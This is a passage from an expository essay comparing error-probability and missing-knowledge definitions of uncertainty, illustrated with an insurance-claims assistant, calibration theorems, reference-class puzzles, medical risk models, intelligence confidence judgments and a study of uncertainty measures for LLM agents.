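If the report is already in another department's inbox, the assistant is uncertain, but by Galbraith's definition the insurer is not, because the organization possesses the information. The plumber knows the cause whether or not the insurer has the report. Likewise, Shannon's imagined observer has the 81 bits a second that the recipient is missing.

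The report is relevant to whether to pay the claim. But if the assistant only had to decide whether to book the family a hotel for the night, which the policy covers whatever caused the damage, it would be certain about that decision without knowing any more about the pipe. By a strict test, a fact is relevant only if learning it could change what someone does. Decision theorists build on this test when they calculate how much loss learning a fact would be expected to prevent.

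On the narrow version, whether someone is uncertain depends on their means of finding out. An employee with a telephone could get the report from the plumber, so the employee is uncertain about B. If the assistant must decide alone and can only read the file, it cannot get the report, and B becomes like A. The same dependence appears in physics, where entropy originated. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, traces the link between entropy and missing information to Ludwig Boltzmann's work of 1894. Boltzmann's entropy relates to the number of states a physical system could still be in after someone has recorded everything observable about it on a large scale. An observer who could see finer detail would have fewer possibilities left.

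Time matters in the same way. On the narrow version, if the plumber's office closes at four, the employee is uncertain about B at noon but not at half past four, although nobody has learned anything in between. On the broad version, the employee is uncertain at both times.

A complete statement about B therefore has three parts: the assistant does not know what caused the damage, the cause determines whether to pay, and an employee could find out the cause by phoning the plumber before four. The broad version needs only the first two.

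### What a named gap adds to a probability

Unlike "70%", that statement includes what is missing, who has it and a possible next step. A measurement in bits also lacks this information. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to his engineering problem, and B's 0.88 bits would be the same if the missing document were a photograph or a weather record. Someone has to describe the gap as well as measure it to get the practical benefit.

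Describing what is unknown also helps people choose a remedy. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) include uncertainty among their criteria for deciding how much of a job to automate. They identify its two main sources as lack of information and lack of understanding. They note that AI can reduce uncertainty by gathering information, while people have ways of reaching a good enough decision when some uncertainty remains. If claim B lacks a plumber's report, software could request it. If the report has arrived but can be read two ways, the insurer may need someone who understands plumbing.

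Another advantage of a named gap over a probability is that people can check it in a single case. Anyone can open the file and see whether it contains a plumber's report. Even if the assistant were overconfident and gave its answer a 90% probability, its statement that the report is missing would still be true.

But the assistant has to notice a gap before it can name it. On Matsnev's shopping tasks, agents told to report how much was missing from a request still did poorly at deciding when to ask questions. If neither the assistant nor the employee realizes that the cause of the damage matters, they won't know that anything is missing and will have no reason to phone the plumber.

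## Where the two definitions agree and where they differ

Error probability and entropy both follow from a single formula and differ only in what the decision-maker stands to lose.

### One formula for both measures

*Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (DeGroot, 1962) represents an experimenter's knowledge as a probability distribution over possible states of the world. An uncertainty function assigns each distribution a number that is zero or higher. Many functions meet this requirement, so DeGroot suggests choosing one based on how the experimenter will use the knowledge. If the experimenter can list the available actions and the loss from each action in each state, these losses should determine the function.

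*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* builds on this idea. In symbols, its measure of uncertainty as the lowest expected loss is

U(p) = minₐ E[loss(a, z)]

Here p is the probability distribution, a is an action, z is the true state, and E is the average over the possible states, weighted by p.

Suppose the action is to name one answer, and a wrong answer costs 1 while a right one costs nothing. The expected loss from naming answer k is the probability that k is wrong, or 1 − pₖ. The best action is to name the most probable answer, so

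U = 1 − max p

which is the error probability. For claim A it is 0.30.

Now suppose the action is to state a probability for every possible state, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true one. Someone who believes p but states q expects to lose −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ, which splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first part is the entropy of p, which does not depend on what the person states. The second part is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The person therefore minimizes expected loss by stating p, and the minimum is the entropy, which is 0.88 bits for claim A.

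Other losses give other measures. The Brier score, for instance, gives q(1 − q), the penalty that remains even for an honest forecaster.

In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) measure uncertainty by how much worse a decision-maker does than someone who knows everything. They find that every concave function that is zero at certainty equals this shortfall for some decision. A function is concave if blending two beliefs gives at least as much uncertainty as the two beliefs have on average. Error probability and entropy both meet these conditions, so neither is mathematically better justified as the general measure of uncertainty. Under the broad version of the missing-knowledge definition, which counts everything relevant that someone doesn't know, choosing between them means choosing a loss function.

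### When the lowest expected loss is not the error probability

U describes the best action available, regardless of what someone actually does. In the night-driving example, U is 0.20 even for the driver who veers right by mistake and has a 0.80 probability of being wrong.

The two also separate when some errors cost more than others. Suppose claim A has a 70% probability of being valid, paying an invalid claim costs 4, and refusing a valid one costs 1. Paying has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and refusing has one of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The insurer should refuse, even though the refusal has a 70% probability of being wrong. A high error probability is then no sign of a bad decision. (An insurer might have good reasons not to treat its customers' losses this way, but the arithmetic is the same for a doctor who orders a cheap test for an unlikely but deadly disease.)

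Mistakes in a model's beliefs carry over to both error probability and entropy, so switching from one measure to the other does not correct them. If an assistant assigns 95% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, its beliefs imply an error probability of 0.05 and an entropy of 0.29 bits. The actual frequencies would give 0.40 and 0.97 bits. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore warns against reading a model's uncertainty as a measure of its performance, and recommends checking the model against outside data.

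### Equal confidence with different entropy

With only two possibilities, error probability and entropy always rank cases in the same order. Both are highest when the probabilities are equal and fall as the probabilities move apart. An error probability of 0.30 always corresponds to an entropy of 0.88 bits, so anyone who knows one figure can calculate the other.

With three or more possibilities this no longer works. The table shows three sets of beliefs about what caused some damage.

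| Probabilities of the possible causes | Confidence in the best answer | Entropy | Fewest causes that add up to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two causes at 50% each | 50% | 1 bit | 2 |
| One at 50%, ten at 5% each | 50% | 2.66 bits | 9 |
| One at 60%, forty at 1% each | 60% | 3.10 bits | 31 |

The first two rows have the same confidence, but the second has more than twice the entropy. Under Shannon's rule for splitting a choice into stages, learning whether the leading answer is right takes 1 bit in both rows. If it is wrong, the first row leaves only one other cause, while the second leaves ten equally likely ones. Identifying the right one of those ten takes another 3.32 bits half of the time, which adds 1.66 bits on average.

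The third row has both the highest confidence and the highest entropy. Someone choosing the least uncertain of the three cases would pick the third by error probability and the first by entropy.

The more useful order depends on the job. For a builder who has time to repair only one thing before a storm, the first two rows are equally bad and the third is slightly better. For an investigator who has to keep looking until they find the cause, the first row is by far the easiest.

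The last column suits a more cautious decision-maker. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, considers an agent that wants the best result it can secure with, say, 90% probability. This agent can do just as well by considering only a well-chosen set of states that has at least a 90% chance of including the true one, and preparing for the worst case in that set. For example, a plumber who wants a 90% chance of having the right part in the van needs parts for two causes in the first row and nine in the second. According to Simeone, an agent that maximizes its expected result needs the full posterior, because any action's expected result can depend on the probability of every state.

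### What someone can still learn

The two definitions disagree about the insurance claims in a way that changing the loss cannot produce. Each claim has only two possibilities, because the assistant's answer is either right or wrong.

| Claim | Error probability | Entropy | Bits that someone can learn in time | Error probability that someone can remove in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
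| B | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Measuring uncertainty in errors or in bits puts the claims in the same order, both for the uncertainty now and for the part that someone can remove before the deadline. So the broad version of the missing-knowledge definition ranks these claims as the error-probability definition does, but the narrow version ranks them differently.

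*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives a general formula for the narrow version. Reducible uncertainty is the current U minus the U that would remain, on average, after new data arrive. Calculating it requires a loss, a method for updating beliefs, and a policy for gathering data. For claim B, the policy would include whether anyone can phone the plumber. The paper first defines the split for unlimited data, but then advises practitioners to estimate the reduction from a realistic amount, which an insurer with a deadline has to do anyway.

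The choice of loss also affects the narrow version when a document would help without settling the matter. DeGroot defined the information in an experiment as the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose a photograph has a one-in-three chance of raising the probability that a claim is valid from 70% to 90%, and would otherwise lower it to 60%. Entropy would fall on average from 0.88 to 0.80 bits. The error probability would stay at 0.30 on average, because the assistant would answer "pay" whatever the photograph showed. If uncertainty means entropy, the assistant lacks 0.08 bits that it could obtain. If it means error probability, the photograph contains no information. The choice can therefore affect whether someone decides to request the photograph.

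All these measures agree when one signal is a version of another with randomness added. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that the original then lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as the noisier version by every concave measure. For example, no such measure would rank a randomly blurred copy of the photograph above the photograph itself. The measures can rank two sources differently only when neither is a noisier version of the other, as with a photograph and a plumber's report.

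### More confident and more uncertain

People can become more uncertain about a quantity while becoming more confident in their estimate of it. *Confidence, Uncertainty, and the Use of Information* (Peterson and Pitz, 1988), a study of people predicting unknown quantities, uses "confidence" for the belief that a given prediction is correct and "uncertainty" for people's beliefs about which values the quantity might have.

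Four experiments varied the amount of information available and how difficult the task appeared. More information raised people's confidence, especially when each person saw several amounts rather than just one. It also raised their uncertainty about the quantity. Making the task look harder lowered confidence when the same people saw both harder and easier versions, but not when separate groups each saw one version.

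Peterson and Pitz proposed that people use information for different purposes when judging what a quantity might be and when judging whether a prediction is right. In the first case, information suggests possible values, and the more values people can think of, the more uncertain they are. In the second, people use information to evaluate the prediction, and are swayed by conspicuous features they believe make predictions accurate. For example, an employee who knows only that a ceiling is wet may think of one typical repair cost. After reading that the house is old, that wires run above the ceiling and that the tenants waited a week to report the leak, the employee can imagine several other costs, but may also feel better prepared to choose one.

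A single piece of evidence can properly leave someone less sure, as DeGroot noted in a later paper, *Changes in Utility as Information*, so Peterson and Pitz's claim that the rise in uncertainty is inconsistent with statistical theory needs some qualification. If an assistant is 95% sure that a pipe burst and a plumber's note lowers this to 60%, the error probability and the entropy both rise. Theory rules out only a rise in average uncertainty across all the evidence the person thought might arrive. People whose first beliefs were too narrow will be surprised more often than they expected, so their uncertainty can reasonably rise on average.

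There is some evidence that this happened. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities* (1986), Peterson and Pitz asked people either for a single estimate or for a low and a high figure, with a 5% chance that the true value was below the low figure and a 5% chance that it was above the high one. People put the two figures too close together, which is a sign of overconfidence. When they had more information, they expressed more uncertainty by putting the figures further apart, and their predictions became more accurate, so their overconfidence fell.

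Ratings of confidence seem to respond less well. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found across three studies that extra information raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. They suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use what they learn. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but they give a reason to ask people for a range of values as well as a rating. *Capturing richer information*, a study of survey questions that people answer with an interval, warns that the width of an interval and a person's stated confidence may have different causes. For instance, someone can be fully confident that the numbers on a die run from one to six, so a wide range need not indicate doubt.

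In some tasks, people's judgments of how likely they are to be wrong and how much is unknown rise and fall together. In *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, people bet on their own perceptual judgments, such as where a stimulus was or which of two pitches was higher. Across four experiments, their bets correlated with objective measures of how precisely they perceived the stimuli, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value. A blurred sensation affects both judgments because it makes many locations plausible and any one answer less likely to be right, whereas an extra fact about a house doesn't affect them so simply.

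### Defining one quantity and testing for the other

Researchers on AI agents sometimes define uncertainty as missing knowledge and then judge the measure by whether it predicts errors. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, do this in a general formula for agents that work through many steps. An agent that books flights might ask for a customer's identification, look up a reservation and then change it. Each step has an action by the agent and usually an observation, such as the customer's reply or a result from the database. The uncertainty of the whole interaction is

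U(interaction) = U(start) + Σ [U(action) + U(observation)]

where the start is the task and the customer's first request, and each later term is the uncertainty about that event given what came before. If U is entropy, the sum equals the entropy of the entire interaction. It measures how hard it would be to predict everything that the agent, the customer and the database will do.

Oh and colleagues also require that a well-calibrated agent's average uncertainty be lower in interactions that earn a higher reward, usually the successful ones. Uncertainty must then rise with the probability of failure, but entropy does not guarantee this.

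Suppose an agent makes ten random choices, each between two actions that would work equally well, such as asking for a surname before or after a booking number. These choices add 10 bits of uncertainty and no risk of failure. Another agent chooses at random between two flights, one of which is wrong, which adds 1 bit and a 50% probability of failure. Measured by total bits, the safe agent is far more uncertain.

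Oh and colleagues recognize this problem and list as an open question how to tell whether an agent is uncertain because it doesn't know the right action or because several actions are right. They also point out that summing uncertainty over steps leaves out what an agent learns by asking. Asking the customer a question adds two non-negative terms to the sum, even if the answer removes the doubt that would have caused a failure. They outline an alternative that subtracts the information gained when an agent asks a useful question or looks up a relevant fact.

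They tested three simpler measures on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Two agents each attempted 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks once. Two of the measures were calculated from the probabilities that the agent's model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its own messages and commands. Negative log-likelihood is high when the tokens the model produced were improbable, and token entropy is high when many tokens were plausible. The third measure was the agent's stated probability that its current response or action was correct. The researchers averaged each measure over the interaction.

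The table gives the AUROC of the two token measures for identifying failed interactions, and of stated confidence for identifying successful ones.

| Agent and tasks | Success rate | Negative log-likelihood | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
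| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Several of these figures are near chance, so the measures barely predicted success in those cases. For Kimi-K2.5, both token measures were slightly worse than chance on retail tasks, and the better figures on telecom tasks rest on only four failures. The correlations with success or failure were statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. Low uncertainty near the end of an interaction was not reassuring either, because an agent can become certain of a wrong course of action. On telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply late in the failed interactions than in the successful ones.

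These results are a good reason not to use the averages to decide which of these agents' interactions a person should check. They are much weaker evidence about the entropy of a whole interaction, because nobody calculated it. The token measures left out the customer's first request and all the observations, and they averaged over the steps instead of adding them up as the formula does. Observations are hard to include because the agent's model is poor at predicting what a customer will write. Oh and colleagues found that the agent's model and the model playing the customer gave markedly different probabilities to the customer's messages.

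Token entropy also depends on wording. If a model is equally likely to write "your refund is on its way" or "we have sent your refund", its entropy rises even though both sentences mean the same thing. The model's probabilities may be poorly calibrated too, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge.

A perfectly calculated sum could correctly measure what was unknown and still fail to predict success, as in the example of the ten harmless choices. Such a failure would show that much of what was unknown did not affect success. Under a definition limited to knowledge relevant to the decision, most of those bits should not have been counted.

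The stated-confidence figures don't test the error-probability definition any better, because the agent gave the probability that each step was correct, whereas the test concerned the whole task. If an agent must get ten steps right, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, its average confidence is 95% but its chance of success is about 60%.

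## Problems with defining uncertainty by the probability of error

Counting the mistakes in a thousand decisions is easier than determining the probability of a mistake in any one of them, or whether a stated probability is accurate.

### One case, many groups

If the assistant's 70% is a frequency, it depends on the reference class, which is the group of claims that someone chooses to put claim A in. If the data give no reason to choose one group over another, they don't provide a single probability that the assistant's answer on claim A is wrong. If uncertainty is defined as the probability of error, there is then no fact about how uncertain the assistant is about claim A.

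*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, so the group that fits him best contains nobody else. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% judging by everyone who attended, 10% judging by the former scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians.

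(These numbers in fact prove that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them was both a scout and a Canadian. If 20 people had paid, the puzzle would stand, with 98% in place of 99%.)

The usual reply is that confidence is a credence, and someone can have a credence about Alfred without putting him in any group. But Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that credences have the same problem. If any coherent credence will do, then 98% and 10% are equally good, and it is unclear why anyone should act on either. If credences have to match known frequencies, somebody must still choose the frequency. Hájek argues that other interpretations of probability also either have this problem or avoid it by giving no guidance. He suggests treating all probabilities as conditional, so that "10%, given that Alfred was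 a scout" and "33%, given that he is Canadian" are both true. He concedes that this leaves open which of them to use. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly concludes that the real question is which objective considerations should constrain credences.

*Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* (Peden, 2018) sets out the rules for this choice that the philosopher Henry Kyburg worked on for decades. One rule prefers the more specific group when two groups conflict. Under this rule, a gardener judging whether a greenhouse flower will bloom in March should use the record for that species in greenhouses rather than the record for the species in general. Roth and Tolbert describe a case in which someone ignored the more specific group. The historian John Hope Franklin was one of the few black members of a Washington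 club where most of the attendants were black, and a white woman there ordered him to fetch her coat, even though all the attendants wore uniforms.

Specificity doesn't settle Alfred's case, because neither the scouts nor the Canadians are a subset of the other. Kyburg's system then gives the shortest range that covers both figures, so the probability that Alfred didn't pay is 10% to 33%. An assistant that answers "he paid" has a confidence of 67% to 90%. That seems a fair summary of the evidence, but an organization that sends every case below 80% to a person can't tell from it whether to send this one.

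### Models that agree on the average and differ on the patient

Such disagreements can be large in medicine. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. There were 100 models, each trained on a different random sample, for each of 594 combinations of choices that a researcher might make. These choices included the type of model, the definition of tumour size, and whether the training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö.

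With 10,000 simulated patients in each sample, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one patient. When only the random sample varied and the other choices stayed fixed, the average span was 4 points. Yet the models did well as a group, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93.

The disagreement between models can change a patient's treatment. If doctors recommend surgery when the estimated risk is 10% or more, an average of 11% of the models would lead to different advice for a patient than the majority would. The figure was 12% with 400 training patients, so larger samples hardly helped. Barreñada and colleagues still think such models are worth using, because a model can improve results across a population even when its estimate for any one patient is unreliable. They want doctors to use the estimate as one part of a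 conversation with the patient.

Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions made in bulk. Suppose two models both fit an insurer's overall figures but disagree about 1,000 claims. One model gives each of these claims an 80% probability of being valid, and the other gives 60%. Whatever share of the 1,000 the insurer finds were valid, at least one model is wrong by 10 points or more. The insurer corrects that model on those claims, which lowers its Brier score, and looks for the next large batch of disagreements. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end, leaving two models that seldom disagree by much. By Roth and Tolbert's rough calculation, about 34,000 cases would bring two fairly accurate models within 5 points of each other on 95% of people.

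The ovarian cancer results don't contradict this, because ordinary training doesn't include the correction step. A hospital in Leuven could apply the correction to a model from Rome if it had enough Leuven patients with known outcomes. The correction can't help Alfred, since a group of one is too small to show that either model is wrong. An insurer can therefore defend its error probabilities for large batches of claims much better than its error probability for claim A.

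### Calibration without opening a file

Calibration is the standard test of stated confidence, but an assistant can pass it without reading the claims it judges. If 70% of the claims are valid, the assistant can approve every claim with 70% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. So calibration alone isn't enough to make an error probability good.

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), made the same point about a weather forecaster who always gives the long-term frequency of rain. He also describes a forecaster who learns from the weather so far, and who after r rainy days out of n puts the probability of rain tomorrow at (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the share of rainy days approaches a fixed value, the forecasts approach it too, and they are calibrated.

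Suppose it rains on 80% of days after a rainy day and 20% of days after a dry one. Half of all days are rainy in the long run, so the forecaster ends up giving a 50% chance of rain every day, although anyone who remembered yesterday's weather could do better. The fault appears if someone checks only the days after rain, when the forecasts average 50% but it rains 80% of the time.

Checks of this kind are one good reply to the objection. A model is multicalibrated if its average prediction matches the actual frequency in every one of a chosen collection of groups. The assistant that gives 70% to every claim would fail this test if, for example, 90% of burst-pipe claims and 50% of storm claims were valid. Roth and Tolbert explain that developers can always produce a multicalibrated model, and that the amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the smallest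 group gets rarer. Another reply is to use a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which also rewards a forecaster for distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones.

Both replies fix the test of confidence, though someone still has to choose the groups. But neither distinguishes claim A from claim B, because an assistant can be right equally often on complete and incomplete files.

### Why forecasters can't find their own bias

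Dawid proved a theorem that makes it difficult for forecasters to notice their own poor calibration and allow for it. The theorem applies to a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns whether it rained before making the next forecast. It assumes that the forecaster's credences obey the laws of probability, which statisticians call coherence. Someone then picks days to test, using only information available before each day's outcome. The forecaster must be certain that, as the number of test days grows without limit, the average forecast on those days will get arbitrarily close to the share of them on which it rained.

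The proof depends on each forecast already using everything the forecaster knows. By the forecaster's own credences, the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast is zero on average, whatever happened on earlier days. These daily differences are like winnings from fair bets with small stakes, so their average approaches zero over a long series.

Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that they consider the next day's maximum equally likely to exceed or not. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded it 80 times. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. But they still give even odds for day 101, because each forecast was supposed to have taken the earlier results into account. Most people would start naming higher temperatures. Dawid thought this sensible but showed that it is incoherent, because the forecaster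 would be giving the same event two different probabilities on the same information.

Defining uncertainty as the probability of error is awkward because the probability that a coherent forecaster assigns to being wrong leaves out the possibility that all the forecaster's probabilities are biased in the same direction. Other people often want to know about that possibility most.

In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to guarantee much. For example, someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane also doubted that the theorem's forecaster could exist, since nobody can work out in advance how they would respond to every possible observation. Real people who revise their method after a bad year are reacting to something they hadn't thought through.

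Dawid recommended treating one's own credences as a hospital would treat a diagnostic program, using them while the results are good and fixing or replacing them when they aren't. He doubted, but did not rule out, that any coherent set of credences could take full account of its own track record. Oakes (1985) proved that none can. The remedy is simple for the insurance assistant because the employees who audit it don't have to share its credences, but a person working alone has no such outside check.

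The theorem also assumes that forecasters learn the outcomes. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), coherent forecasters who don't learn them, and who regard a set of events as interchangeable, expect to be calibrated on those events only if they also regard them as independent. An assistant that never learns which claims were valid can therefore coherently suspect itself of bias, but it has no record to confirm the suspicion.

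Some statisticians rejected the long-run test altogether. *The calibration question* (1984) dismisses limiting frequencies as irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event, and proposes a definition under which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. If the long-run test was already too easy to pass, this definition is easier still, since Kadane's odd-and-even forecaster would satisfy it.

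### The evidence behind the number

Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin or knows anything about it. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, so someone who calls heads is equally likely to be wrong with either coin. Yet most people would say they know much more about the first coin. If uncertainty depends partly on how much one knows, the probability of error does not fully measure it.

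In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its "weight". New evidence can increase the weight while lowering the probability. In Peden's example, a forecast of calm weather lowers the probability that tomorrow will be windy but adds to the evidence about it. Charles Sanders Peirce had earlier given the example of estimating the share of red beans in a bag. If half the beans in a sample are red, the estimate is 50% whether the sample contains two beans or a thousand, but only the larger sample gives much reason to trust it.

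Karl Popper used a coin to illustrate what he called the paradox of ideal evidence. Before anyone tosses the coin, the probability of heads on some later toss is 1/2. After a million tosses, almost exactly half of them heads, the probability is still 1/2. By the usual definition, evidence is relevant to a statement only if it changes the statement's probability, so the million tosses are irrelevant. Popper took this as an argument against treating probabilities as degrees of belief, because a belief based on a million tosses seems quite different from one based on none.

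The best reply is that the evidence changes how far new evidence would move the credence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a probability resilient if learning other things would barely change it, and James M. Joyce argued in 2005 that weightier evidence tends to make credences more resilient. Dawid's formula (r + 1)/(n + 2) shows the effect. It gives the correct credence for someone who starts by considering every possible bias of the coin equally likely.

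| | Coin never tossed | Coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 50% | 50% |
| The same, after one more toss lands heads | 66.7% | 50.05% |
| The same, after ten more tosses all land heads | 91.7% | 50.5% |
| Probability now that the next two tosses both land heads | 33.3% | 25.0% |

As the last row shows, the thousand tosses don't change the probability of one head, but they lower the probability of two heads in a row from a third to a quarter. The evidence therefore does change the full set of credences, which answers Popper's objection.

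This is a better defense of credences than of the error-probability definition. Someone who records only "50%" for each coin discards the other rows. Resilience also distinguishes claim A, whose 70% cannot change before the deadline, from claim B, but nobody can calculate resilience from the confidence alone.

Resilience isn't a perfect measure of evidence either. A person who is convinced, for no good reason, that the untossed coin is fair may hold to 50% as firmly as someone who has seen a thousand tosses.

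Kyburg proposed measuring weight by the width of a range of probabilities. In the version that Peden defends, weight is 1 minus the difference between the top and bottom of the range. If we know nothing about a coin, its range is 0 to 1 and its weight is 0. With the usual 95% margin of error, the coin tossed a thousand times has a range of about 0.47 to 0.53 and a weight of 0.94.

On this measure, more evidence can reduce weight, which Keynes assumed was impossible. Peden describes an urn with 90 red tickets and 10 blue ones. The probability of drawing a blue ticket is exactly 10%, so the weight is 1. Then someone learns that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where between 20% and 100% of the tickets are blue. The probability now ranges from 0.2 to 1, and the weight falls to 0.2. The lower weight seems to describe correctly how vague the evidence has become. But the person has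 also learned that blue is at least twice as likely as it seemed, so a vaguer probability isn't necessarily a worse basis for a bet.

### How security officials use the difference

In 2002 US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Readers could take this to mean that the judgement was about 90% likely to be true, or that it was perhaps 60% likely and most analysts accepted that estimate. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser use "confidence" to mean how sound analysts think the basis for a judgement is, as distinct from the judgement's probability. They divide this basis into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the judgement might change with further study.

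The distinction affected a decision in 2007, when President George W. Bush considered striking a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. CIA director Michael Hayden was virtually certain that it belonged to a weapons programme. But his agency hadn't found the other facilities that such a programme would need, so he could report this conclusion only with "low confidence". Bush decided against a strike, partly because his policy required evidence of an imminent threat. Analysts also thought the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so there was time to learn more.

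Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials generally use such information. In August 2016 they gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington three invented scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and limits on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. The analysts had either little reliable evidence or a lot, disagreed either slightly or significantly, and either did or didn't think further investigation could change their estimate substantially. The researchers assigned these details at random. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, whether to act, whether to gather more information first, and how hard the action would be to defend ethically and in public.

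Probability and each of the three parts of the basis affected at least two of the four ratings. Three of these four factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings of whether to act, and the effect of reliable evidence was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The prospect of a changed estimate affected willingness to wait twice as much as it affected any other rating.

Disagreement among the analysts made participants more willing to wait mainly when more study was unlikely to help, which the researchers hadn't expected. In that case, disagreement raised willingness to wait from 4.3 to 5.0 out of 7. Some officials apparently wanted to delay even though they had just read that waiting would probably teach them little. When more study could change the estimate, participants were about equally willing to wait whether the analysts disagreed (5.3) or not (5.2).

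A second experiment asked 1,000 people recruited online to make political forecasts and rate all three parts of the basis for each forecast. They gave the three parts identical ratings only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed between questions in consistent ways. So people don't need special training to distinguish the parts.

These experiments show that people respond to the basis of a probability, but not whether they should. In standard decision theory, someone who has to act at once should treat a well-supported 60% and a poorly supported 60% alike, as Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge. But they argue that reliable evidence still matters ethically, because many people think a government shouldn't harm anyone on a hunch, even a good one. Even in standard theory, the possibility of learning more matters when the decision can wait. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change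 uses separate scales for how likely a finding is and for the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts.

### What counts as correct

An answer can have a 30% probability of being wrong only if something would make it wrong. Suppose an insurance policy covers "sudden" water damage, and a pipe dripped for a week before it burst. Everyone agrees on the facts, but two experienced assessors disagree about whether the damage was sudden. If nothing makes one of them right, the probability that paying the claim is correct is undefined. The employee who has to decide may still be very uncertain, like the Israeli officers who had to choose between options they found equally attractive.

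The insurer can reply by choosing a standard. For example, it might count "pay" as correct if a majority of three senior assessors would approve the claim. The assistant's 70% then describes an event that the insurer can check, so calibration makes sense again. But the assistant is now predicting what the assessors would decide. If all three are unduly suspicious of claims from one neighbourhood, an assistant that shares their suspicion will be well calibrated and often highly confident. Measurement scientists face a related problem because they can't compare a result with a true value that nobody knows.

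For other questions, people learn the right answer late, or only in some cases. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 100 customers appeal, and an ombudsman overturns 60 of the refusals. If the ombudsman's rulings are the standard, the error rate is 60% among the appeals. Among all the refusals, it could be anything from 6%, if the other 900 were all right, to 96%, if they were all wrong. The insurer can narrow this range by sending a random sample of those 900 for review. Until it does, the assistant's stated confidence in its refusals is almost impossible to check.

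A wrong prediction isn't necessarily a bad one, even when the answer is clear and comes promptly. Barreñada and colleagues point out that two patients with the same characteristics can have different outcomes even under the best possible model, and that this doesn't invalidate the prediction. Similarly, if bin Laden hadn't been in the compound, the judgement that he was there would have been wrong, but the decision to launch the raid might still have been reasonable given the evidence.

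The error-probability definition is useful only if a correct answer means one that turns out to be true, so a very uncertain decision can also be a very good one. If a decision instead counted as correct whenever it was the best one available on the evidence, an ideal reasoner would never have any probability of error, however little it knew. For example, a gambler who calls heads on a fair coin would be correct every time, since no other call is better, and so wouldn't be uncertain at all.

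People who review decisions often care more about the reasoning than about whether the conclusion was right. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake about Iraq was failing to ask rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion. That criticism would have been just as fair if Iraq had turned out to have weapons of mass destruction.

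## Problems with defining uncertainty by missing knowledge

Defining uncertainty as missing knowledge avoids some of the problems with error probabilities, since it needs neither a reference class nor a single correct answer. It still has problems because people are sometimes sure of things that are false. They also disagree about what anyone could find out, overlook possibilities, and don't always work out what follows from the facts they have.

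### Certain and mistaken

Suppose a claim file contains a forged report from a plumber that attributes the damage to a burst pipe, which the policy covers. The real cause was a slow leak, which the policy doesn't cover. The assistant doesn't suspect the forgery and is certain that the insurer should pay.

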